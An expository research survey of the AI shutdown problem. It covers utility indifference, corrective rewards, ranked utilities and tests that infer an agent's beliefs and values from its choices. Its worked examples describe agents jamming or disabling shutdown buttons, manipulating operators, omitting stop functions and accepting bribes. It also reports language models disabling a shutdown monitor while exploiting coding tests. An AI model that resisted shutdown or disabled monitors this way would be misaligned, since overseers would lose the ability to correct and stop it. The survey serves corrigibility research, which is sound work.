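An inspector would therefore have to confirm that the two states have equal expected utility after every action the agent might take. Armstrong suggests that people with a cruder, understandable version of the agent's utility function can partly check this by comparing the two states' average utilities across any set of situations they can tell apart. These averages must also use the agent's own probabilities, as *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out for all such methods. Suppose the designers underestimate the agent's prospects by 2 units, so that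 leaving the button alone is worth 10 without a press but only 8 with one. Its expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Jamming the button lowers utility by 0.1 in either state but cuts the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 7.9 = 9.7, and the agent jams the button.

### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the idea to agents that act over many steps and whose designers want to replace one reward function, R, with another, R′, after time t. Just after the change, the agent receives a single corrective reward

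C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected if R had stayed in force and V(R′) is what it expects under R′. Their transition theorem guarantees that the agent's behavior is optimal for R up to time t and optimal for R′ afterwards. Before the change, the agent expects V(R′) + V*(R) − V(R′) = V*(R), so only R affects its choices. After the change it already has C, so only R′ does.

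Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It loses 1 point if it asks for ID or if a random human check, which happens 1% of the time, catches a wrong decision. It gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can judge a customer's age correctly by eye two times in three. If it maximizes the total, it gives everyone a wristband, because that earns 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. A corrective reward between the two stages cancels the effect of the drink points on the first decision. The expected penalty is then 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband and 1/300 for going by appearance, so the robot goes by appearance.

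Corrective rewards can also keep a learning algorithm from learning to avoid interruptions. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of an action partly from the action the agent takes next. If operators often force the agent to take a worthless action at some point, Sarsa learns to avoid the steps leading up to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke correct for this by adding a reward equal to the value of the action the agent would have taken minus the value of the forced one. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia page on these proposals, cautions that such fixes work because these simple learners do not understand that interruption interferes with their goals.

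The transition theorem gives the agent no reason to keep the correction, C. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that deleting C would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′), so that the agent keeps a small stake in the new reward. An inspector of the exact version would have to confirm that C cancels all of the agent's expected gain from R′, at whatever point the agent has reached when the reward changes.

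### Failures of utility indifference

The most serious failure is that the agent can have an incentive to leave out the shutdown mechanism itself. Suppose it is writing control software for construction machinery, and including a stop function would lower the value of its work from 10 to 9.99. Shutting down scores 5 with the stop function and −1,000 without it, because the machines would keep running. If the button is pressed, compensation makes up the difference between working and shutting down, which is 9.99 − 5 = 4.99 with the stop function and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 without it. A press is therefore worth 9.99 to the agent with the stop function and 10 without it, so the agent leaves the function out.

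Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however bad the consequences, and that the result also covers successors that ignore shutdown commands. They trace the problem to the requirement that the agent behave exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button. A U_N-maximizer would not give up anything for a stop function, so an agent that imitates one exactly cannot do so either.

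The agent's preferences can also be inconsistent over time, a problem Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Suppose that in the morning the agent expects 10 from its work and 5 from shutting down, so its compensation is 5. By noon its prospects from work have risen to 30, and the compensation should be 25. If the morning agent still uses its own figure of 5, it values a press at noon at 10 and carrying on at 30. It then has a reason to stop its later self from recalculating, so that the later self will resist the press. The designers can avoid this by writing the future recalculations into the utility function from the start, but then the compensation makes up for any damage to the agent's prospects under U_S, as it did with the stop function.

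Soares and colleagues describe another failure, in which the agent arranges for the button to be pressed after bad news. A coin toss will give the agent 10 units on heads and nothing on tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that its operators would press it. With or without the arm, an inspector would find that the agent values both button states equally, at 10 with it and 5 without, so confirming the equality does not rule out manipulation.

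Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, considers two conditions on an agent that should be indifferent to some event:

- *Weak indifference*: if action A has higher expected normal utility than B when the event happens, and also when it does not, the agent prefers A.
- *Sane pure bets*: if A and B make the event equally likely and A has higher expected normal utility, the agent prefers A.

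In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist who is so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected utility |
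|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to bet against whichever country the courier visits, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. Weak indifference requires it to prefer sending any given bet to the country the bet backs, because that saves the fee whoever wins. Together these preferences form a cycle through all four options, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions in every situation.

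The compensated agent meets weak indifference but accepts bad bets. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, even when a press is very likely. A commenter on the post would rather give up the betting condition. For example, an AI might be able to improve human intelligence either through careful research or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. If neither option carries a real chance of shutdown and the virus scores higher, the condition requires the AI to choose the virus. This is a good reason not to treat the condition as a safety requirement, but the paperclip bet is still a bad one.

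### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what else has to be true for utility indifference to keep people in control. Their target, weak shutdown instructability, has three parts. The human asks for shutdown whenever that would be better than letting the agent continue, the agent obeys every request that actually comes, and shutting down does no harm on average. They proved that utility indifference achieves this under four conditions:

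- If the agent's first action is the best one for its normal goal given that no shutdown request comes, the human remains vigilant enough to ask for shutdown when needed.
- After any such action, the agent can still shut down fully, including any subagents it has built.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human will ask for shutdown and some chance that they will not.
- Whatever the agent does, shutting it down does no harm on average.

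These are conditions on the human and the environment, and the first two rule out most of the known failures by assumption. Carey and Everitt also give a case where the first condition fails. An operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and the agent's normal reward favors manipulating the operator. The indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. But the operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, so their expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 for shutting the agent down. In a variant called causal indifference, the agent plans for both instructions while ignoring its own influence over them. This variant needs only one first action that keeps shutdown possible, but it fails in the same case.

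The proof also requires a large enough penalty k for carrying on after a shutdown request. Suppose the agent receives a garbled message that has a 1% chance of being a request, and its remaining work is worth 10. Stopping forfeits an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and continuing carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × k, so the agent stops only if k is above 990. An inspector would have to confirm the size of k as well as that the agent values both button states equally. If the agent ignores the message, k may be too small or the agent may think a request is less likely than 1%, and an observer cannot tell which from its choice.

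### Holtman's balancing term and penalty

Holtman keeps the compensation, and in the car factory the compensated agent did not lobby at any of the lobbying strengths shown. Holtman also places the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can alter it. The agent judges possible futures by its present reward function, and a successor with a different one would usually build the wrong cars. The agent therefore has some reason to protect its reward function, including the part that applies after a press. Holtman argues that the negative result of Soares and colleagues comes partly from a model in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

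Protecting the reward function does not protect the equipment the agent will need after the button is pressed. In one simulation, electric-car production will break down at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3. The compensated agent does nothing to prevent this, because until the press it plans as if it will always build petrol cars. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value the agent could achieve under its shutdown goal falls below 5. With the penalty, the agent gives up the car. It also chooses to build a second assembly line that responds to stop signals over one that doesn't but takes the same resources to build. With compensation alone, it is indifferent between the two. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, which led it to choose the stoppable line but gave it a weak motive to lobby.

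The simulations also show where the design fails. The agent deleted its own compensation in return for a bribe of six petrol cars, though not for four. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the bribe had to be about 5,000 cars. The agent also pressed or disabled the button when doing so happened to raise production by 1%, because compensation removes only the incentive created by the change of goal.

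Besides checking the equality at each possible press, an inspector must confirm that the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain by letting its ability to shut down lapse, and that the normal goal gives the agent no separate reason to want the button pressed or disabled.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, does not use a shutdown utility function. The designers first give the agent a free option to refuse shutdown or any other change to its goal, so it has no reason to spend resources on other ways of preventing one. They then reward each action according to the long-run value that action would have under the original goal *if the agent refused*, even when it accepts, and add a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent is also myopic: it maximizes only the reward for its current action, which it receives as soon as it chooses.

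For the agent with the jammable button, with shutdown worth 0 under the original goal and δ set at 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Jam the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the button, accept shutdown | 8.1 | 9.1 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. It receives the bonus whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. Hudson proved that the transformed goal does not reduce performance before the first request. The result does not cover agents that directly value the survival of their own goals. The agent also has no reason to avoid blocking requests if it can do so without losing anything. To deal with successors, Hudson adds a large penalty for actions that create incorrigible agents,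 but assumes that the designers already know which actions those are.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to do this. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time with the ordinary goal of passing the tests and 1.0% of the time with the transformed goal. The models could therefore follow such a goal when a prompt described it, but the experiment doesn't show that training would give them one.

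A positive bonus is easier to observe than an equality because it leads the agent to accept whenever refusing would be just as easy. But a far-sighted agent that expects to benefit from looking cooperative would also accept. An inspector would therefore have to confirm that the agent values nothing after its current action, and that its reward for accepting equals its forecast for refusing plus the bonus.

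### Nayebi's ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces indifference with a strong preference for deferring to people. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utility functions, one each for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference.

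Suppose the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, and task utility can range from −10 to 10. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, so acting without approval lowers the agent's total score by 200. The agent could gain at most 120 from truthfulness, 50 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task, a total of 190, so it waits. The designers do not have to predict what the agent could gain and offset it, and small errors in the weights do not matter as long as the gaps remain. But if task utility could range from −20 to 20, the possible gain would be 210, and the agent would no longer be guaranteed to wait.

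For a single decision, Nayebi proved that this agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. A further theorem covers many rounds and utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly, but only under severe conditions. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one, and α₄ the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The theorem requires a safety margin, which is at most α₄, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights. That total is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent must care very little about the future. Even then, the bound on the chance of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about 1.1 billion.

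An inspector would have to confirm the limits on task utility and the gaps between the weights, and that each function measures what its name suggests. The limits and gaps are inequalities, so approximate measurements could be enough. But an attacker might alter the agent after the inspection, and Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave. One could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given computer program stops, so such a procedure could also decide whether any program will eventually stop, which is impossible. Checking an agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

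## Equivalence proof: indifference to the button and disbelief in it

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that if an agent cannot influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, and gets the same reward after a press whatever it does, it behaves exactly like an agent that thinks a press is impossible. They call this *effective disbelief*, because the agent acts as if it disbelieves in the press, whatever it actually predicts. An inspector who cannot read the agent's utility function, and so has to judge it by its choices, therefore cannot tell whether it is unconcerned about the button or mistaken about it.

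### The proof

Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent observes and acts for a fixed number of steps. A *history* is the record of its observations and actions so far, a *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action after any history, and the reward R depends on the complete history. An event is *unriggable* if, after any history, its probability is the same under every policy. If operators press the button when they dislike the agent's work, the press is riggable even if the agent cannot reach the button, because the agent can change the probability of a press by working differently. A tester could make the press unriggable by letting a random number generator decide when to press.

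Let p be the probability of an unriggable press, given the history so far. Let N be 1 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does.

The disbelieving agent drops every future that contains a press and scales up the probabilities of the other futures until they add up to 1. It values a policy π at

D(π) = E[N · R | π] / (1 − p).

The other agent keeps the correct probabilities, but it receives R only if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a constant c. It values the same policy at

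V(π) = E[N · R | π] + p · c = (1 − p) · D(π) + p · c.

Because the press is unriggable, p is the same for every policy. Going from D to V therefore multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number and then adds the same amount. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the two agents have the same best policies. This is Theorem 13 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, and it holds after every history in which p is still below 1.

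The constant c can be any number. Suppose a press has probability 0.2, and the agent can choose plan A, worth 10 if nobody presses the button, or plan B, worth 8.

| Agent | Value of a press | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks a press is impossible | none needed | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Is indifferent to a press | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4 | 1.6 |
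| Dreads a press | −100 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 100 = −13.6 | 1.6 |
| Hopes for a press | 100 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 100 = 26.4 | 1.6 |

All four agents choose plan A. The difference between the plans is smaller for the three agents with correct beliefs, but every difference between plans is multiplied by the same factor, 0.8, so this amounts to a change of units. Varying the probability of a press doesn't distinguish the agents either. When it is 0.9, the difference for those three agents falls to 0.2, and they still choose plan A.

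The compensating term in utility indifference is supposed to make a button press worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. If the designers got the value of a press wrong by 100 units, the agent would still choose the same plans as long as it had no influence over the button. No test under those conditions can check the size of the compensation.

Bets on the button do not distinguish the four agents either. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one that expects a fair toss but gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because the second agent loses the bet only on heads, when its reward is fixed anyway. Likewise, all four agents in the table would accept a bet that gains 1 unit if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. An agent that gave a press a probability of 0.2 and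 still cared about losses after it would value that bet at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −199.2 and refuse it. So the bet can show that an agent ignores what it would gain or lose after a press, but not why it does.

Designers can also use effective disbelief on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply it to their concert robot, which gave everyone an "18 and over" wristband so that it could sell more drinks later. Humans check only 1% of customers, and the modified robot's reward counts only for customers they check. A check always corrects a wrong wristband, so handing out extra ones no longer sells extra drinks. For a customer who looks old enough, and is with probability 2/3, the values are now as follows:

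- Give a wristband: 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, from a drink sold to an adult or a penalty for a teenager.
- Withhold it: 2/3 × (1 − 1) = 0, because an adult brings both a penalty and a sale.
- Ask for ID: 2/3 × 1 − 1 = −1/3, because asking always costs a point.

The robot gives the wristband. For a customer who looks too young, the same three values are −1/3, 0 and −2/3, so the robot withholds the wristband. Anyone who inferred the robot's beliefs from this behavior would conclude that it expects a check on every customer, when it correctly expects a check on only 1 in 100.

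### When the agent cares how the shutdown goes

An agent has no reason to prepare for a button press if its reward afterward is constant. Most operators would want an agent that does prepare, for example by making sure the machinery it controls will stop safely. Such an agent does not act as if it believed the button would never be pressed, but its beliefs and values are still mixed together in its choices.

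Suppose an agent runs a factory and can give up some output now to install a system that will stop the machines safely if somebody presses the button. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to a press, and let d be how much better it thinks a safe stop is than an unsafe one. The system matters only if the button is pressed, so it adds p × d to the agent's expected utility. The agent will install it if the output it gives up is worth less than that.

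| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Importance of a safe stop | 1 | 0.2 |
| Value of a unit of output if there is a press | 1 | 0.2 |
| Value of a unit of output if there is no press | 1 | 1.8 |
| Most output it will give up for a safe stop | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first agent gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the system and the second gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Both value a unit of output given up now at 1, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 both equal 1. Both will therefore give up 0.08 units for the system but not 0.12. They would also value side bets in output equally, because a unit received only after a press is worth 0.1 to each and a unit received only without one is worth 0.9 to each.

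Refusals are equally ambiguous. An agent that will not give up 0.01 units for a safe stop might put the chance of a press at 0.9 and the importance of stopping safely at 0.01, or it might put the chance at one in a million and the importance at 5,000. It would be reasonable to worry about the agent's values in the first case, but in the second it mainly needs better information about the button.

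Soares and colleagues' compensated agent, which has no stop function, also behaves the same as an agent that thinks nobody will ever press the button, because neither gives up anything to make a stop safe.

### Designs that work on the belief side

If disbelief and indifference lead to the same choices, designers could try to set what the agent assumes about the button and leave its utilities alone. The Arbital page on Armstrong's proposal describes an agent that always treats the probability of a press as 0.25. It values an action a at

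0.75 · E[U_N | no press, a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press, a],

where U_N is its normal utility function and U_S its shutdown utility function. Changing the actual probability of a press does not change the weights, so the agent should have no reason to try. Unlike the compensated agent, it also has a reason to prepare for shutdown, because a quarter of the total comes from U_S.

As long as the button is unriggable, a belief and a value are again interchangeable. Suppose the designers make the agent assign a probability of 0.25 to a press, when the actual probability is 0.05. The agent then ranks actions just like one with correct beliefs that multiplies its utilities by 5 after a press and by about 0.79 otherwise, since 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and 0.95 × 0.79 ≈ 0.75. In effect, the designers' choice of 0.25 sets how much effort the agent will put into shutting down well.

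The design fails once the agent can link the button to other events. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If the agent does nothing, the first term of its formula is 0.75 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.75. It could instead arrange to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press, so the first term rises to 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent acts as though it had cut the risk of a hit from 99% to 25%. In the same way, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and treat its chance of winning as 75%.

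Replacing 0.25 with a more accurate number does not remove the problem. According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the agent looks for a stable action. An action is stable if it is best when the probability of a press is fixed at some q, and if taking it makes the actual probability q. The asteroid case may have no such action. If the agent treats a press as 1% likely, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid hits, which makes a press 99% likely. If it treats a press as 99% likely, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely.

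Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces conditioning on "no press" with an *intervention*, written do(no press). Conditioning restricts the agent to futures where nobody presses the button, which gives it evidence about whatever would have led to a press. An intervention directly sets the button to unpressed in the agent's model and leaves the button's usual causes as they were. The asteroid then remains 99% likely to hit no matter what the agent has arranged, so linking it to the button achieves nothing. One concern, raised on Arbital, is that an agent reasoning this way may give very low probability to the actual world, where the button does depend on other things.

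*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post from 2024, proposes an agent built from such interventions. The AI contains two subagents, one that maximizes the normal utility function under do(no press) and one that maximizes the shutdown utility function under do(press). They must agree on every action, and if they cannot, the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing.

Each subagent treats the other's case as impossible, so it will agree to give the other full control if that case occurs. The AI therefore pursues its normal goal if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does. Before then, either subagent can veto anything it considers worse than the default, so the shutdown subagent should veto building a successor that ignores the button. The post also argues that the AI will not manipulate the button, because neither subagent's model contains anything that could affect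 it, but calls this its least certain claim. The design gives the AI no reason to keep the button working or its operators alive.

A commenter objected that this AI will lose bets because it treats the button as independent of the human who presses it. Suppose the operator reaches for the button with probability 0.2, and the button goes down if and only if the operator reaches for it. Someone offers the AI a bet that pays 10 if only one of these two events happens and costs 1 otherwise.

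| Point of view | Chance of a mismatch | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent that assumes no press | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
| Subagent that assumes a press | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 |
| Someone with correct beliefs | 0 | −1 |

If both subagents care about the stakes, they accept the bet, and the AI loses 1 unit every time. The commenter did not think this ruled out the design, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. However, the commenter knew of no argument that they must be inefficient in this particular way. One suggested fix adds a subagent that has correct beliefs and cares only about winning the AI's internal bets. Nobody in the discussion could show whether that would bring back a motive to influence the button.

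Another remark in the discussion is that the probability of a press an observer would infer from the AI's behavior mostly reflects how much bargaining power each subagent has, since the two share control by bargaining. If the designers gave the normal subagent most of the power, as the post recommends, the AI would seem to think a press unlikely even if its model of the world contained an accurate forecast. According to one reply, the intervention changes the AI's planning and not its actual beliefs. Behavior that looks like disbelief can therefore come from a false belief, from a utility function that is constant after a press, or from a planner that overrides a correct belief.

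Thorstad raises a related concern about agents that ignore their influence over how long they run. He compares them to a taxpayer who reasons, "Either I will go to jail or I won't, and in both cases I'd rather have kept the money." The taxpayer overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad is criticizing a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that rewards agents for making every possible length of run equally likely. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The fully trained agent presses it half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. Some such loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that gave full weight to the benefits of running longer would have a motive to resist shutdown. The lost bets are harder to defend, since the AI could turn them down and still shut down on command.

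### Where the equivalence ends

The proof fails if the agent can influence the button, because p then varies between policies, and so does p · c. The agents that value a press at 10, −100 and 100 can then make different choices.

The compensated agent of Soares and colleagues is a partial exception, since it still maximizes E[U_N | no press] when it can influence the button. But an agent with an ordinary false belief would not behave this way. In the coin-toss example, the compensated agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails. An agent that merely thought the button was disconnected would expect the arm to have no effect on the coin, so it would not spend resources building it.

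The equivalence also ends when the button is pressed. Once p reaches 1, the formula for the disbelieving agent divides by zero, so the theorem no longer determines what that agent will do. It might decide that the signal is a fault and carry on working, whereas Soares and colleagues' agent switches to its shutdown utility function and shuts down. Two agents that behaved identically until the press could therefore differ in whether they shut down.

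Carey and Everitt's proof for utility indifference covers only shutdown requests that actually come, so an agent that never receives one meets that standard automatically. Full obedience requires that the agent would shut down if an intervention produced a request, even in situations where the human would not normally make one.

Some kinds of new evidence can also make the agents choose differently. If both factory agents see a warning light and interpret it the same way, they continue to choose alike, as the two husbands did after the scan. But suppose the operators announce that a random draw will press the button with probability 0.5, and both agents believe them. The first agent's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the second's stays at 0.5. The first will now give up to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of output for a safe stop, but the second will still give up only 0.1.

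A shutdown request may also change what the agent expects to happen if it carries on. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about avoiding catastrophe should treat a request as a sign that its work may lead to one. Suppose its work is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. If a request raises that estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the agent prefers to shut down. Its preference before the request was a poor guide to what it would do afterwards. An agent that dismissed the request as meaningless, or had no objection to the catastrophe, would still prefer to carry on. Thorstad's argument is therefore a reason to find out what the agent believes and values, but not a reason to assume that it will respond well.

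### Why a verifier needs to know which agent it is

All these agents can be treated as one for predicting further choices under the same conditions. But a verifier usually has to approve an agent for use under conditions that differ from the test, and the agent's beliefs may also change. The next table gives the most output each of four agents would give up for a safe stop, before and after it learns that a press has probability 0.5. Each agent values a unit of output given up now at 1.

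| Agent's original probability of a press | Importance of a safe stop | During the test | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In any realistic test, the first two agents would both refuse to give up units for a safe stop, and a verifier might reject both, even though the second only needs accurate information. The last two would both pass a test that required them to give up 0.08 units, but only the third would still accept the loss if it rose to 0.3 units after the news.

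People's wishes can change, and so can the agent's beliefs. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot whose user may or may not want the conversation to continue. One version leaves the user alone and obeys instructions. Another manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. Both stop when the user really wants them to, so we could not tell them apart from a record of when they stopped. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative version would leave them with a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent can protect people against every such change of mind only if it is fully obedient and makes sure that they ask for shutdown whenever they need it. The guarantee covers only changes that do not make people less vigilant.

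False beliefs about the button can hide dangerous values as well as good ones. Suppose two agents value uninterrupted work at 10 and think their shutdown button is disconnected. One would value a working press at 10 and the other at −100, but they make the same choices as long as they hold that belief. Then both learn that the button works and has a 0.2 chance of being pressed. Both can disable it, which would reduce the value of their work from 10 to 9. The first agent leaves the button alone because doing so has an expected value of 10. The second disables it because leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

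## When the agent can affect the button: what resistance and compliance reveal

An agent that can influence its shutdown button has to weigh one button state against the other, so its choices begin to show how it values them. This happened when the agents that valued a press at 10 and at −100 learned that their buttons worked. The economist Jacques Drèze worked out a general version of this idea in the late 1950s. It is the strongest reply to the claim that behavior gives no evidence of whether an agent is indifferent to shutdown.

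Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, imagines an Olympic archer who is indifferent between betting $100 on winning and betting $100 on losing. The archer might not be indifferent if the bets were for $100,000, because a prize that large for losing could make it worthwhile to miss on purpose. Drèze calls this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a householder with too much fire insurance may become careless about fire.

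Drèze also describes a way to detect such influence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the archer's prize goes with winning or with losing. An archer who plans to win or lose depending on the toss wants it to happen before the contest, while one without such a plan doesn't care when it happens. The same test works for a button. Suppose an agent thinks it can set the chance of a press anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and a fair coin will attach a prize worth 10 to "pressed" or "not pressed". If the toss comes first, the agent expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 7. If the toss comes afterwards, it expects 5. If it doesn't otherwise care about the button, it would pay up to 2 for an early toss. An agent that values "not pressed" at 100 more than "pressed" would keep the chance at 0.2 whatever the coin showed, so it would pay nothing.

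### Influence multiplied by stakes

In the simplest model of resistance, an agent can give up c units of utility to lower the chance of shutdown by an amount it estimates as d. If continuing is worth D more to it than shutdown, it resists when the expected gain, dD, is greater than c.

Two agents might both think resistance would certainly work. One expects a shutdown but cares little about it, and the other thinks a shutdown very unlikely but cares a great deal.

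| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown if it does nothing | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Chance of shutdown if it resists | 0 | 0 |
| How much better continuing is (D) | 1 | 100 |
| Most it will pay to resist (dD) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Most it will pay once both put the chance at 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |

Both agents resist when resisting requires a sacrifice of less than 0.9 and comply when it requires more, so a tester who varies only the size of the sacrifice can't tell them apart. But if both come to believe that shutdown is 90% likely unless they resist, the second will be willing to sacrifice a hundred times as much as the first.

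Resistance is still informative. An agent that gives up utility only to avoid a press must prefer continuing, so it isn't indifferent. Because d cannot be more than 1, D must also be greater than the amount given up. If an agent gives up 5 units to keep running, D is more than 5 but could be 5,000.

Whether the agent resists also depends on what resistance uses up. Computing time, for example, may be worthless to the agent after a shutdown, so it loses nothing by using it if resistance fails. Let q be the chance of shutdown if the agent does nothing, and set the value of shutdown at 0. The agent then compares (1 − q + d) × (D − c) for resisting with (1 − q) × D for doing nothing, and resists when dD is greater than (1 − q + d) × c. Suppose it is sure of being shut down unless it resists, gives resistance a 1% chance of working, and values continuing at 50. It would give up at most 0.5 worth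 of something it values whether or not it is shut down, but up to 50 worth of computing time. A tester who assumed that computing time kept its value after a shutdown would overestimate dD by a factor of 100. The two agents in the table would still behave alike, since each is certain it will survive if it resists and so counts the full loss.

### Prizes that depend on the button

A tester can separate those two agents by changing the stakes, but only if both value the added units alike. Suppose the tester promises each of them 10 extra units if nobody presses the button. Continuing is now worth 11 more than shutdown to the first and 110 more to the second, so the first will pay up to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 to resist and the second only 0.009 × 110 = 0.99. But if the second agent valued each promised unit a hundred times as much as a unit it pays with, it would also pay up to 0.009 × 1,100 = 9.9.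 Without the assumption that they value the units alike, the test can't separate the probability from the scale of utility in the unpressed state.

Drèze's approach deals with scale by using prizes in both states. Suppose an agent can freely set the chance of a press at 0.2 or 0.6, and values a dollar at 0.5 after a press and at 1 otherwise. It chooses 0.2 if the prizes make "not pressed" more attractive and 0.6 if they make "pressed" more attractive.

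| What an extra dollar adds to expected utility | Agent chooses 0.2 | Agent chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar paid only after a press | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Dollar paid only without a press | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

A tester who offers the agent enough lotteries over these prizes can find the ratios between the four results without seeing the probabilities. The first row triples and the second halves. If the lower chance of a press is p, the higher one must be 3p, and 1 − 3p must be half of 1 − p, so p = 0.2. The tester can then work out the relative value of a dollar in each state. The prizes at which the agent switches from one setting to the other show how much it values the states themselves. The tester could not have learned the probabilities, the scales or the difference in level from ordinary bets.

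Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, prove more generally that choices determine the set of probabilities the agent thinks it can bring about, as long as that set is full-dimensional. With two states, this only requires that the agent can change the chance of a press. Otherwise, choices identify the probabilities only in part, and the utilities to the same extent.

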